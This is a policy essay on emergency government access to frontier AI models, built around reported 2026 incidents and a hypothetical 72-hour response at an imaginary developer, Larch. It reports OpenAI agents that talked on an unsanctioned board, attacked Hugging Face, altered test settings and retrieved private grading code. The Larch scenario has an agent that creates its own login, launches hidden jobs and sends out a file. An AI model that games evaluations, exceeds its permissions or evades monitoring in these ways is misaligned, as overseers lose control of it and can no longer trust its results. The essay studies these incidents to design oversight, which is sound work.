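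On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier that month, so many were still waiting. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order is understandable because officials could check a list of institutions but not the whole public.

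Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. If Anthropic summarised CAISI's favourable verdict accurately, the old safeguards were not bad, and in June the company only closed one gap and made some promises. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own account, so outsiders can't tell whether it had reservations.

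Lutnick's letter listed three commitments, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises from Reuters. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list included its promise of early access for government testers, and three more:

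- It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's list explicitly includes early access for testers, but the summaries of Lutnick's list do not. It is therefore unclear whether withholding the next model would count as a breach that would allow Lutnick to restore the controls.

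Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how severe jailbreaks are. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's bypass a low score for added ability. Officials might have disagreed, but both sides would at least have been judging the bypass by the same criteria.

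Voluntary access held up fairly well in the June crisis. The government had tested the model before release, and the company sent its engineers to Washington within two days of the shutdown. The testers had missed the bypass, but no amount of access guarantees that testers will find every one. The bigger problem was that the two sides had not agreed on how to judge a bypass or how to decide whether a model should stay on sale while they judged it. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

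### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar problem later that month, but dealt with it before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. A source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

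OpenAI complied the next day. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder language, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

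The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, even though one of them, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Mitchell that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) again described the delay as a response to a government request.

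The limited preview lasted 13 days, compared with 18 days of export controls on Fable 5. Cooperating early therefore saved OpenAI little time. But OpenAI had not yet released its model to the public, so it didn't have to withdraw a product its customers were using, and it could plan around the delay.

GPT-5.6 is the best example from that summer of access working under pressure. Officials saw the model's abilities before launch, asked for more time and got it. It is a less convincing example of voluntary access. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, which suggests it would have shared the model anyway. It is much harder to know whether OpenAI would have accepted the government's list of customers if its main rival had not just lost two models.

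### The Pentagon dispute

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military use. Courts have been able to reach opposite results because the department acted under two separate laws. According to a court filing by Anthropic (2026), these are 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, the second of which comes from a law on the security of federal supply chains.

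In the first case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in March, five months before it ruled for Anthropic. The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In early June, the Defense Department told the court that it had reaffirmed the designation, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

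Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

None of this shows that testing access failed. Anthropic let one part of the government attack Fable 5's safeguards for weeks while it was suing another part, which is fairly good evidence that access can survive a bitter dispute. But the dispute probably used up goodwill that both sides needed in June. Sacks maintained that the dispute had nothing to do with the export controls, but even if he was right, Anthropic had reason to suspect otherwise.

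### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents came much closer to a failure of access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

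A government responding to this would have wanted the agents' logs, the models themselves, and a quick answer on whether anything was still running. There seems to be no public record that CAISI or UK AISI received any of these. OpenAI may have briefed American officials privately, but the date and contents of any briefing are unknown.

The best-documented access went to METR, a private body, which published its findings the following month. Among governments, the European Commission has the clearest record, but in late November, after making formal requests, it was still asking how many incidents there had been. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit can eventually force a company to hand over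 records, but not while an attack is under way.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have been especially secretive. It called the break-in a "warning shot" and let METR study the agents' reasoning. But the known American arrangements include no published requirement that developers report an accident during internal testing or let officials investigate one. If OpenAI told the US government nothing for a week, it would have broken no known term of any agreement.

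### The cryptography findings of December

On 5 December 2026, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Both had already told the US government. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

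The government acted on the advance notice. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that on 2 December, three days before the companies spoke publicly, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography. The US had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Less than three months earlier, the White House had asked the same two companies to keep new models from British testers, though the models were less sensitive than this finding.

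This is the strongest of the five cases for voluntary cooperation, but several things made it easier than the June one. Specialists can check a mathematical result, which left little room to dispute that the weakness existed. Both companies rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, and they brought forward their own move to the newer standards. Nobody is known to have asked either company to stop selling a product.

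The companies also chose what to report and when. The statement doesn't establish how long they waited, or whether officials could examine the models as well as the findings. Early notice was enough for defenders to start replacing weak cryptography, but officials would have needed more than that if they had to find out what else those models could break.

### Does it pay to cooperate?

A company has a financial reason to give access when doing so costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that government testing delays a model and costs its developer $200 million. If the developer refuses, there is a 10 percent chance that the government blocks the model, which would cost the developer $3 billion. The expected cost of refusing is therefore $300 million, so the developer should cooperate if that removes the risk entirely.

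Now suppose a developer that cooperates still faces a 5 percent chance of the same order. Cooperation then lowers the risk by only five percentage points, which is worth $150 million. The delay costs $200 million, so the developer would lose money by cooperating.

The general rule is that cooperation pays when

(risk after refusing − risk after cooperating) × cost of the order > cost of access

With these figures, cooperation has to lower the risk by more than 6.7 percentage points, so if refusing carries a 10 percent risk, cooperating has to carry a risk below about 3.3 percent. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

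| Situation | Risk after refusing | Risk after cooperating | Value of lower risk | Cost of access | Gain or loss from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation removes the risk | 10% | 0% | $300 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| Some risk remains | 10% | 5% | $150 million | $200 million | −$50 million |
| Some risk remains, but testing is twice as fast | 10% | 5% | $150 million | $100 million | +$50 million |
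| Orders become twice as likely for everyone | 20% | 10% | $300 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| Cooperation removes the risk, but a rival is about to launch | 10% | 0% | $300 million | $400 million | −$100 million |

In the fourth row, the government issues orders twice as often, against cooperative and uncooperative companies alike. Cooperation is financially worthwhile again, but the cooperating developer's total expected cost rises from $350 million to $500 million. Developers would look for other ways to avoid that cost, such as keeping their best models for internal use, where officials have less to block.

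Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 and still received an order in 2026, so cooperating evidently doesn't remove the risk of an order, but there are far too few cases to estimate that risk. In June, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make labs less open with the government, as Nolan reported. That hasn't visibly happened, since Anthropic promised more access afterwards. But it would be hard to see from outside, because a developer could keep sending models to CAISI and quietly stop volunteering versions without safeguards.

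### What the calculation leaves out

Refusing access can damage a company in ways that a government order does not. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. But a developer that cooperates closely with Washington can also lose customers abroad. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers described American power over these models as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to have its own AI. A European hospital choosing a supplier might see no difference between a shutdown by the company and one by its government.

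Developers also care about more than money. Their staff do not want to help criminals break into a power grid, and Anthropic has repeatedly said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. The December disclosure is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid an order, since there is no sign that either company faced one. Shared concern about harm probably makes cooperation more likely than the table suggests, at least when both sides recognise the danger.

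Rivalry, by contrast, discourages cooperation. A two-week delay hurts a company much less if its competitors are waiting too. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, GPT-5.6 was still eight days from its general release, so OpenAI was at a disadvantage for cooperating while Anthropic was selling again. Both were also competing with Chinese open-weight models that no American review was delaying. A developer willing to wait if its competitors did might still refuse because it doesn't expect them to.

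The calculation is least useful when the two sides disagree about the facts. On 12 June, Amodei seems to have believed that officials had misunderstood the bypass and that he could explain it to them. On that view, withdrawing Fable 5 meant a guaranteed loss to prevent a danger that didn't exist, and an order seemed unlikely once officials understood. The officials thought they had proof of a serious flaw and couldn't see why a company that warned so often about AI would leave the model on sale. A bigger penalty wouldn't have helped much, because Amodei didn't expect to incur it, but showing Anthropic the evidence that morning might have.

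## What should an agreement contain if it must work in an emergency?

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that governments should have "off-the-shelf" agreements ready rather than negotiate from scratch in a crisis. The United States has made such agreements with other industries, and two of them have been through real emergencies.

### Airliners on call

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of planes that U.S. airlines promise to the military by contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021), the government created it in December 1951, after the Berlin airlift, under Title I of the Defense Production Act. By 2024 it had about 441 aircraft from 27 airlines.

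The military can call up the airlines' planes in three stages. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilisation. An airline has 24 to 48 hours to have a plane ready after it is assigned a mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's 2014 fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The military controls the missions, but the airlines keep operating and maintaining the planes. Military inspectors examine an airline before it gets a contract and review its record every six months.

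In return, the airlines get the military's routine business. Day to day, the fleet carries more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024).

The military has activated the fleet for three operations:

- **The Gulf War.** In August 1990 it called up 17 passenger and 21 cargo jets. The second stage, in January 1991, raised the total to as many as 77 and 39.
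- **The invasion of Iraq.** In February 2003 it asked 22 airlines for 47 airliners and 31 cargo planes, according to the news site SpaceWar.
- **The evacuation of Kabul.** In August 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees onward from safer places and did not fly into Kabul.

Chenoweth (1993), in the RAND study *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, concluded that the programme worked. Airliners carried more than 60 percent of the troops who flew to or from the Gulf. But the programme had not been activated before in its almost 39 years, and its practical arrangements had gaps. Uncertainty over government insurance complicated the first flights. The military's database didn't always have current information on the airlines' flights, so ground crews sometimes prepared cargo pallets of the wrong size.

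The stages were also too coarse. A review by LMI, a defence research organisation, found that the military didn't necessarily need every plane in a stage, and that airlines' planes sometimes sat partly idle after a call-up. An AI agreement should therefore let officials open one kind of access without opening everything else at the same level.

The comparison with AI fails in three ways. If one airline is late, another can send a similar plane, but nobody else can supply a developer's unreleased model. Testers want information that may embarrass the developer, whereas the military wants transport from the airlines. And a developer can't take back what testers have learned, although an airline does get its plane back.

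### Letting rivals cooperate

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or when they will sell it, which can prevent useful cooperation in an emergency. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.

A company sued over something it did under such an agreement has a defence if it can show that it followed the act and the agreement and wasn't trying to violate antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that Congress replaced a broader immunity with this defence in 1975. Government sponsors must call or approve the companies' decision-making meetings, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can demand the records. According to Covington's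 *FEMA Continues to Push Defense Production Act Authority on Several Fronts* (2020), the defence also covers contract claims but probably not state consumer protection claims.

Before Covid-19, the only agreements concerned shipping for the military. President Trump authorised one for medical supplies on 27 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August, 143 days after Trump's order. It let manufacturers and distributors share information on supplies, capacity and prices. By mid-January 2021, FEMA had put one detailed plan for protective equipment into effect, according to its *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021). In May 2021, FEMA published four plans in the Federal Register (2021), including ones for medical devices and gases.

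A developer doesn't need Section 708 to let a government test its model, because that involves no agreement with a competitor. Section 708 could matter if several developers wanted to agree to give officials 90 days with each new model instead of 30, so that none would fall behind the others by waiting. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law would probably stop them. A joint pause in development carries even more antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. For example, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

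Section 708 is one of the few parts of the act with no expiry date, so officials could prepare an AI agreement now. But the pandemic is an imperfect guide, because the shortage of masks in hospitals was obvious, while developers and officials may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Collusion is also easier among only a handful of frontier developers, and Section 708 gives no protection under European competition law. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would specifically protect good-faith cooperation on AI security risks, but would require companies to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay.

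### What starts access, and how far it goes

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Without agreed **triggers**, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in companies' safety frameworks.

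The trigger for emergency access can be a specific event, such as an AI agent creating its own login, or a general standard, such as a serious risk to national security. Specific events are harder to dispute, but a list of them can miss a new kind of accident. A general standard covers unexpected events but is easier to apply too broadly. An agreement could use both and require a second official's approval when the general standard is invoked.

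A warning sign should trigger emergency access, before any harm occurs. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. If access began only after such an event, it would come too late.

The **level of access** can follow fixed steps or depend on what officials request. Fixed steps are faster, but they can give the government more than it needs, as the Gulf War call-up showed. Requests are more precise but lead to arguments. A reasonable compromise is to make the agent's logs and the affected version of the model available automatically, and let officials choose further access from an agreed list.

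**Deadlines** in hours help preserve evidence, but a company under time pressure may report a guess as fact. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan before a system goes into use. The agreement should therefore set short deadlines for preserving logs and calling the government, and a much longer one for explaining the cause. It should also set deadlines for the government, so a company that has stopped a model knows when it will get an answer.

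### People and connections

For **contacts**, an agreement should include both named individuals and a desk staffed day and night, since each costs little. People who have worked together trust each other more, but a named contact may have changed jobs or be asleep when an emergency happens. Someone at a duty desk can always answer, though that person may know little about the model. Anthropic is already creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and that team could also take emergency calls.

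The company also needs **cleared staff**. Clearing many people takes longer and increases the risk of leaks, but if only a few are cleared, they may not include the engineer who understands the broken system. It would make sense to clear at least two people for each important system, so that one is available when the other is away. Companies can receive secret warnings quickly. During the Kabul evacuation, the military gave the airlines classified briefings several times a week on the dangers at different destinations.

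A permanent **technical connection** is ready at once but gives attackers another way in. Building one during an emergency avoids that risk but might take days or fail. The government and the developer could instead install the connection beforehand, keep it switched off with each side holding a key, and test it every month.

### Secrets, disputed facts and candour

Strict confidentiality protects trade secrets by letting only the testers see what the company provides, but the agency that defends power stations may need details of an attack immediately. Sharing information widely helps defenders but increases the risk of leaks. The agreement could specify in advance who receives each kind of information, so that cyber defenders get the details of an attack but not the company's training methods.

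When the two sides **dispute the facts**, the government can decide alone or ask an independent referee. Officials are accountable to the public and may have secret evidence, but they may also have a quarrel with the company. An independent referee avoids that problem, though most qualified evaluators have ties to developers. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal from August 2026, sensibly suggests that experts diagnose the problem and officials decide how to respond. An agreed severity scale, like the one Anthropic is drafting for jailbreaks, would make the referee's job easier. The referee also needs to see the government's evidence, since the company may be right that officials have misunderstood something.

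**Protection for candid reporting** is probably the hardest term to write. If a company reports an accident and has to withdraw its product the next day, other companies will report less. But complete immunity would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its own mistakes. The agreement could bar officials from using a prompt, honest report as evidence for a penalty, while still letting them contain the danger and investigate independently. Employees need protection too, and Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers.

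CAISI couldn't guarantee such protection by itself. It can't stop California from suing, and a memorandum wouldn't reliably bind other federal departments, so a dependable promise would need a statute.

### Refusing, leaving and practising

The agreement should state the **consequences of refusal**. A severe penalty, such as losing government contracts, is more likely than a mild one, such as a public notice, to make a company cooperate in an emergency, but it also discourages companies from signing. Leaving penalties out doesn't protect the company, because officials could still use export controls or other coercive powers, which are harder to plan for than a penalty set in advance.

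**Notice before withdrawal** involves a similar trade-off. A short period, like the 15 days' written notice in FEMA's agreement, makes joining less risky for companies, while a longer one gives the government more time to find another source of information. For AI, it matters more that a company's duties over an open incident continue until the investigation ends, even if it withdraws from everything else.

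**Drills** can be discussions or live tests. RAND runs exercises in which participants simulate a meeting of the president's senior security advisers about a crisis in frontier AI. These exercises give decision-makers useful practice, but they can't reveal that a login has expired. Live tests can, though they take engineers away from other work, and an unannounced one may fall on the day of a launch. A yearly discussion and a short live test every three months would check both decision-making and technical access without much disruption.

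### Seventy-two hours at Larch

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, autonomously chose a target and carried out a complete attack. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that much research is about preventing a loss of control, but very little is about what to do after one.

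Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, has an unreleased model that works as a coding agent and has permission to edit test scripts. At 2 a.m. on a Thursday, Larch's monitoring detects that the agent has created its own login and started hundreds of jobs on the research computers. The table shows how an emergency agreement could work, and which steps the published information on American and British agreements supports.

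| Hour | What happens | Access opened | Known support today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larch suspends the agent's logins, saves its logs and records the model version | None | None |
| 2 | Larch calls the government's duty desk | The basic facts, including whether anything is still running | None for an internal accident |
| 6 | Cleared staff from both sides compare what they know | A written summary and the agent's permissions | Partial: the CAISI agreements support classified testing, but no known term requires this exchange |
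| 12 | Testers try to reproduce the behaviour | Queries to the same version, with safeguards reduced | Partial: both institutes have tested unreleased models this way, but at no known deadline |
| 24 | Testers check Larch's account of the incident | The agent's reasoning and the compute logs | Partial: UK AISI has probably seen reasoning in tests, but no known term covers compute logs |
| 36 | Inspectors arrive and look for surviving copies of the agent | Access records and interviews with staff | None |
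| 48 | A referee reports on disputed facts, and officials decide what to do | The evidence that each side relies on | None |
| 60 | Testers look for the cause | Activations and fine-tuning, on Larch's machines | None |
| 72 | Access ends unless a senior official renews it in writing | Only what the renewal specifies | None |

Larch must first decide whether to stop the agent. Stopping it immediately may lose the chance to see what it was trying to do, but letting it run may allow the damage to spread. An engineer shouldn't have to make this decision alone at 2 a.m., so the agreement should make stopping the default. If copying the agent's current state takes only seconds, that should happen automatically before the stop.

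At hour 6, Larch reports that it has stopped all 412 jobs. At hour 24, the testers find 415 jobs in the compute logs. The other three are in a second data centre, under an old account that Larch's monitoring doesn't cover. Larch stops them, but one has already sent a large file to an outside storage service. Larch thinks the file contains test data, but the testers fear it contains part of the model's weights.

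A referee can settle this dispute. The storage provider has kept a copy, which the referee opens on an isolated computer and finds to contain test data. So at hour 48, officials don't need to treat the incident as a theft of weights. But Larch's first search missed three jobs, so officials ask the company to keep agents out of the second data centre until it has working monitoring there. They also warn other developers to check their old accounts.

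Even if the testers still don't know by hour 72 why the agent created a login, Larch and the government can tell the public that an internal agent exceeded its permissions and that Larch has stopped it. They can also say who is investigating and when the investigators will next report. The August proposal recommends making this information public, but sharing details only with people who need them if those details could help someone repeat the incident.

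Current agreements best support the testers' queries at hour 12. Larch could make the earlier phone call voluntarily, but in the middle of the night its lawyers would probably want to know first what the government might do with the information.

### What the government can offer

Airlines accept emergency commitments in return for ordinary government business. Officials could give AI contracts only to developers that accept emergency access, and participants in the European exercises saw procurement and public funding as ways to get more information. But a department that relies on a company's model may hesitate to restrict it, and a developer that earns little from the government loses little by refusing. Chenoweth saw a related weakness in the air fleet after the Gulf War, when falling military demand threatened the airlines' reward. She discussed other rewards, including help with access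 to foreign routes and the use of military airfields.

Protection from spies may be more attractive to AI developers. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security also tells agencies to help guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Officials could add classified warnings about particular threats. But withholding this help from a company that refuses to sign would be a mistake, because theft of its weights could harm everyone.

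The government could also agree to pay for accidents that its testers cause. The insurance problems of 1990 are a good reason to settle this beforehand. The government can offer less help in diagnosing a broken model, because technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a few companies (Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, 2025).

### Guarding against abuse

An official could also abuse standing access by declaring an emergency to punish a developer that had criticised the president or refused a military contract. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. Government reviews alone could shape how and when models reach the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

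Competitors could also abuse the system. There is no evidence that the companies that called officials about Fable 5 in June acted in bad faith, but a competitor's call should prompt officials to ask questions rather than automatically give them access.

Requiring somebody outside the administration to confirm the emergency would be a strong check. A judge would be independent but might take too long, so the agreement could let access begin at once and end after 24 hours unless a judge confirms that the trigger occurred. In the Larch example, this would delay nothing, and the deepest access would come only after the judge's decision.

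The agreement should also limit what officials can do with their access. They could use it to investigate the incident, but not to negotiate a contract, inform another company's product or keep the model for military operations. The agreement should ban altering the model for government use, too. Jones Walker argues that forcing a company to remove a model's safety limits produces a fundamentally different system, whose behaviour in high-stakes settings is hard to predict.

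An agreement that limits use should also let others check whether officials keep to those limits. Section 708 is a useful model because it lets departments other than the sponsor inspect the records. An AI agreement could require a log that records everything the testers open and that neither side can edit. After the incident, the company could read all of the log except any classified test questions. An inspector general could read it at any time, but presidents can dismiss inspectors general, so the relevant committees of Congress should also receive a confidential notice of each activation within a few days.

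Finally, every developer should get the same basic terms, and the government should publish them. It could also publish how many times it used emergency access each year and privately give Congress the names of the companies involved. If five of the six uses in a year involved one company, Congress would know to ask why, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a riskier kind of research.
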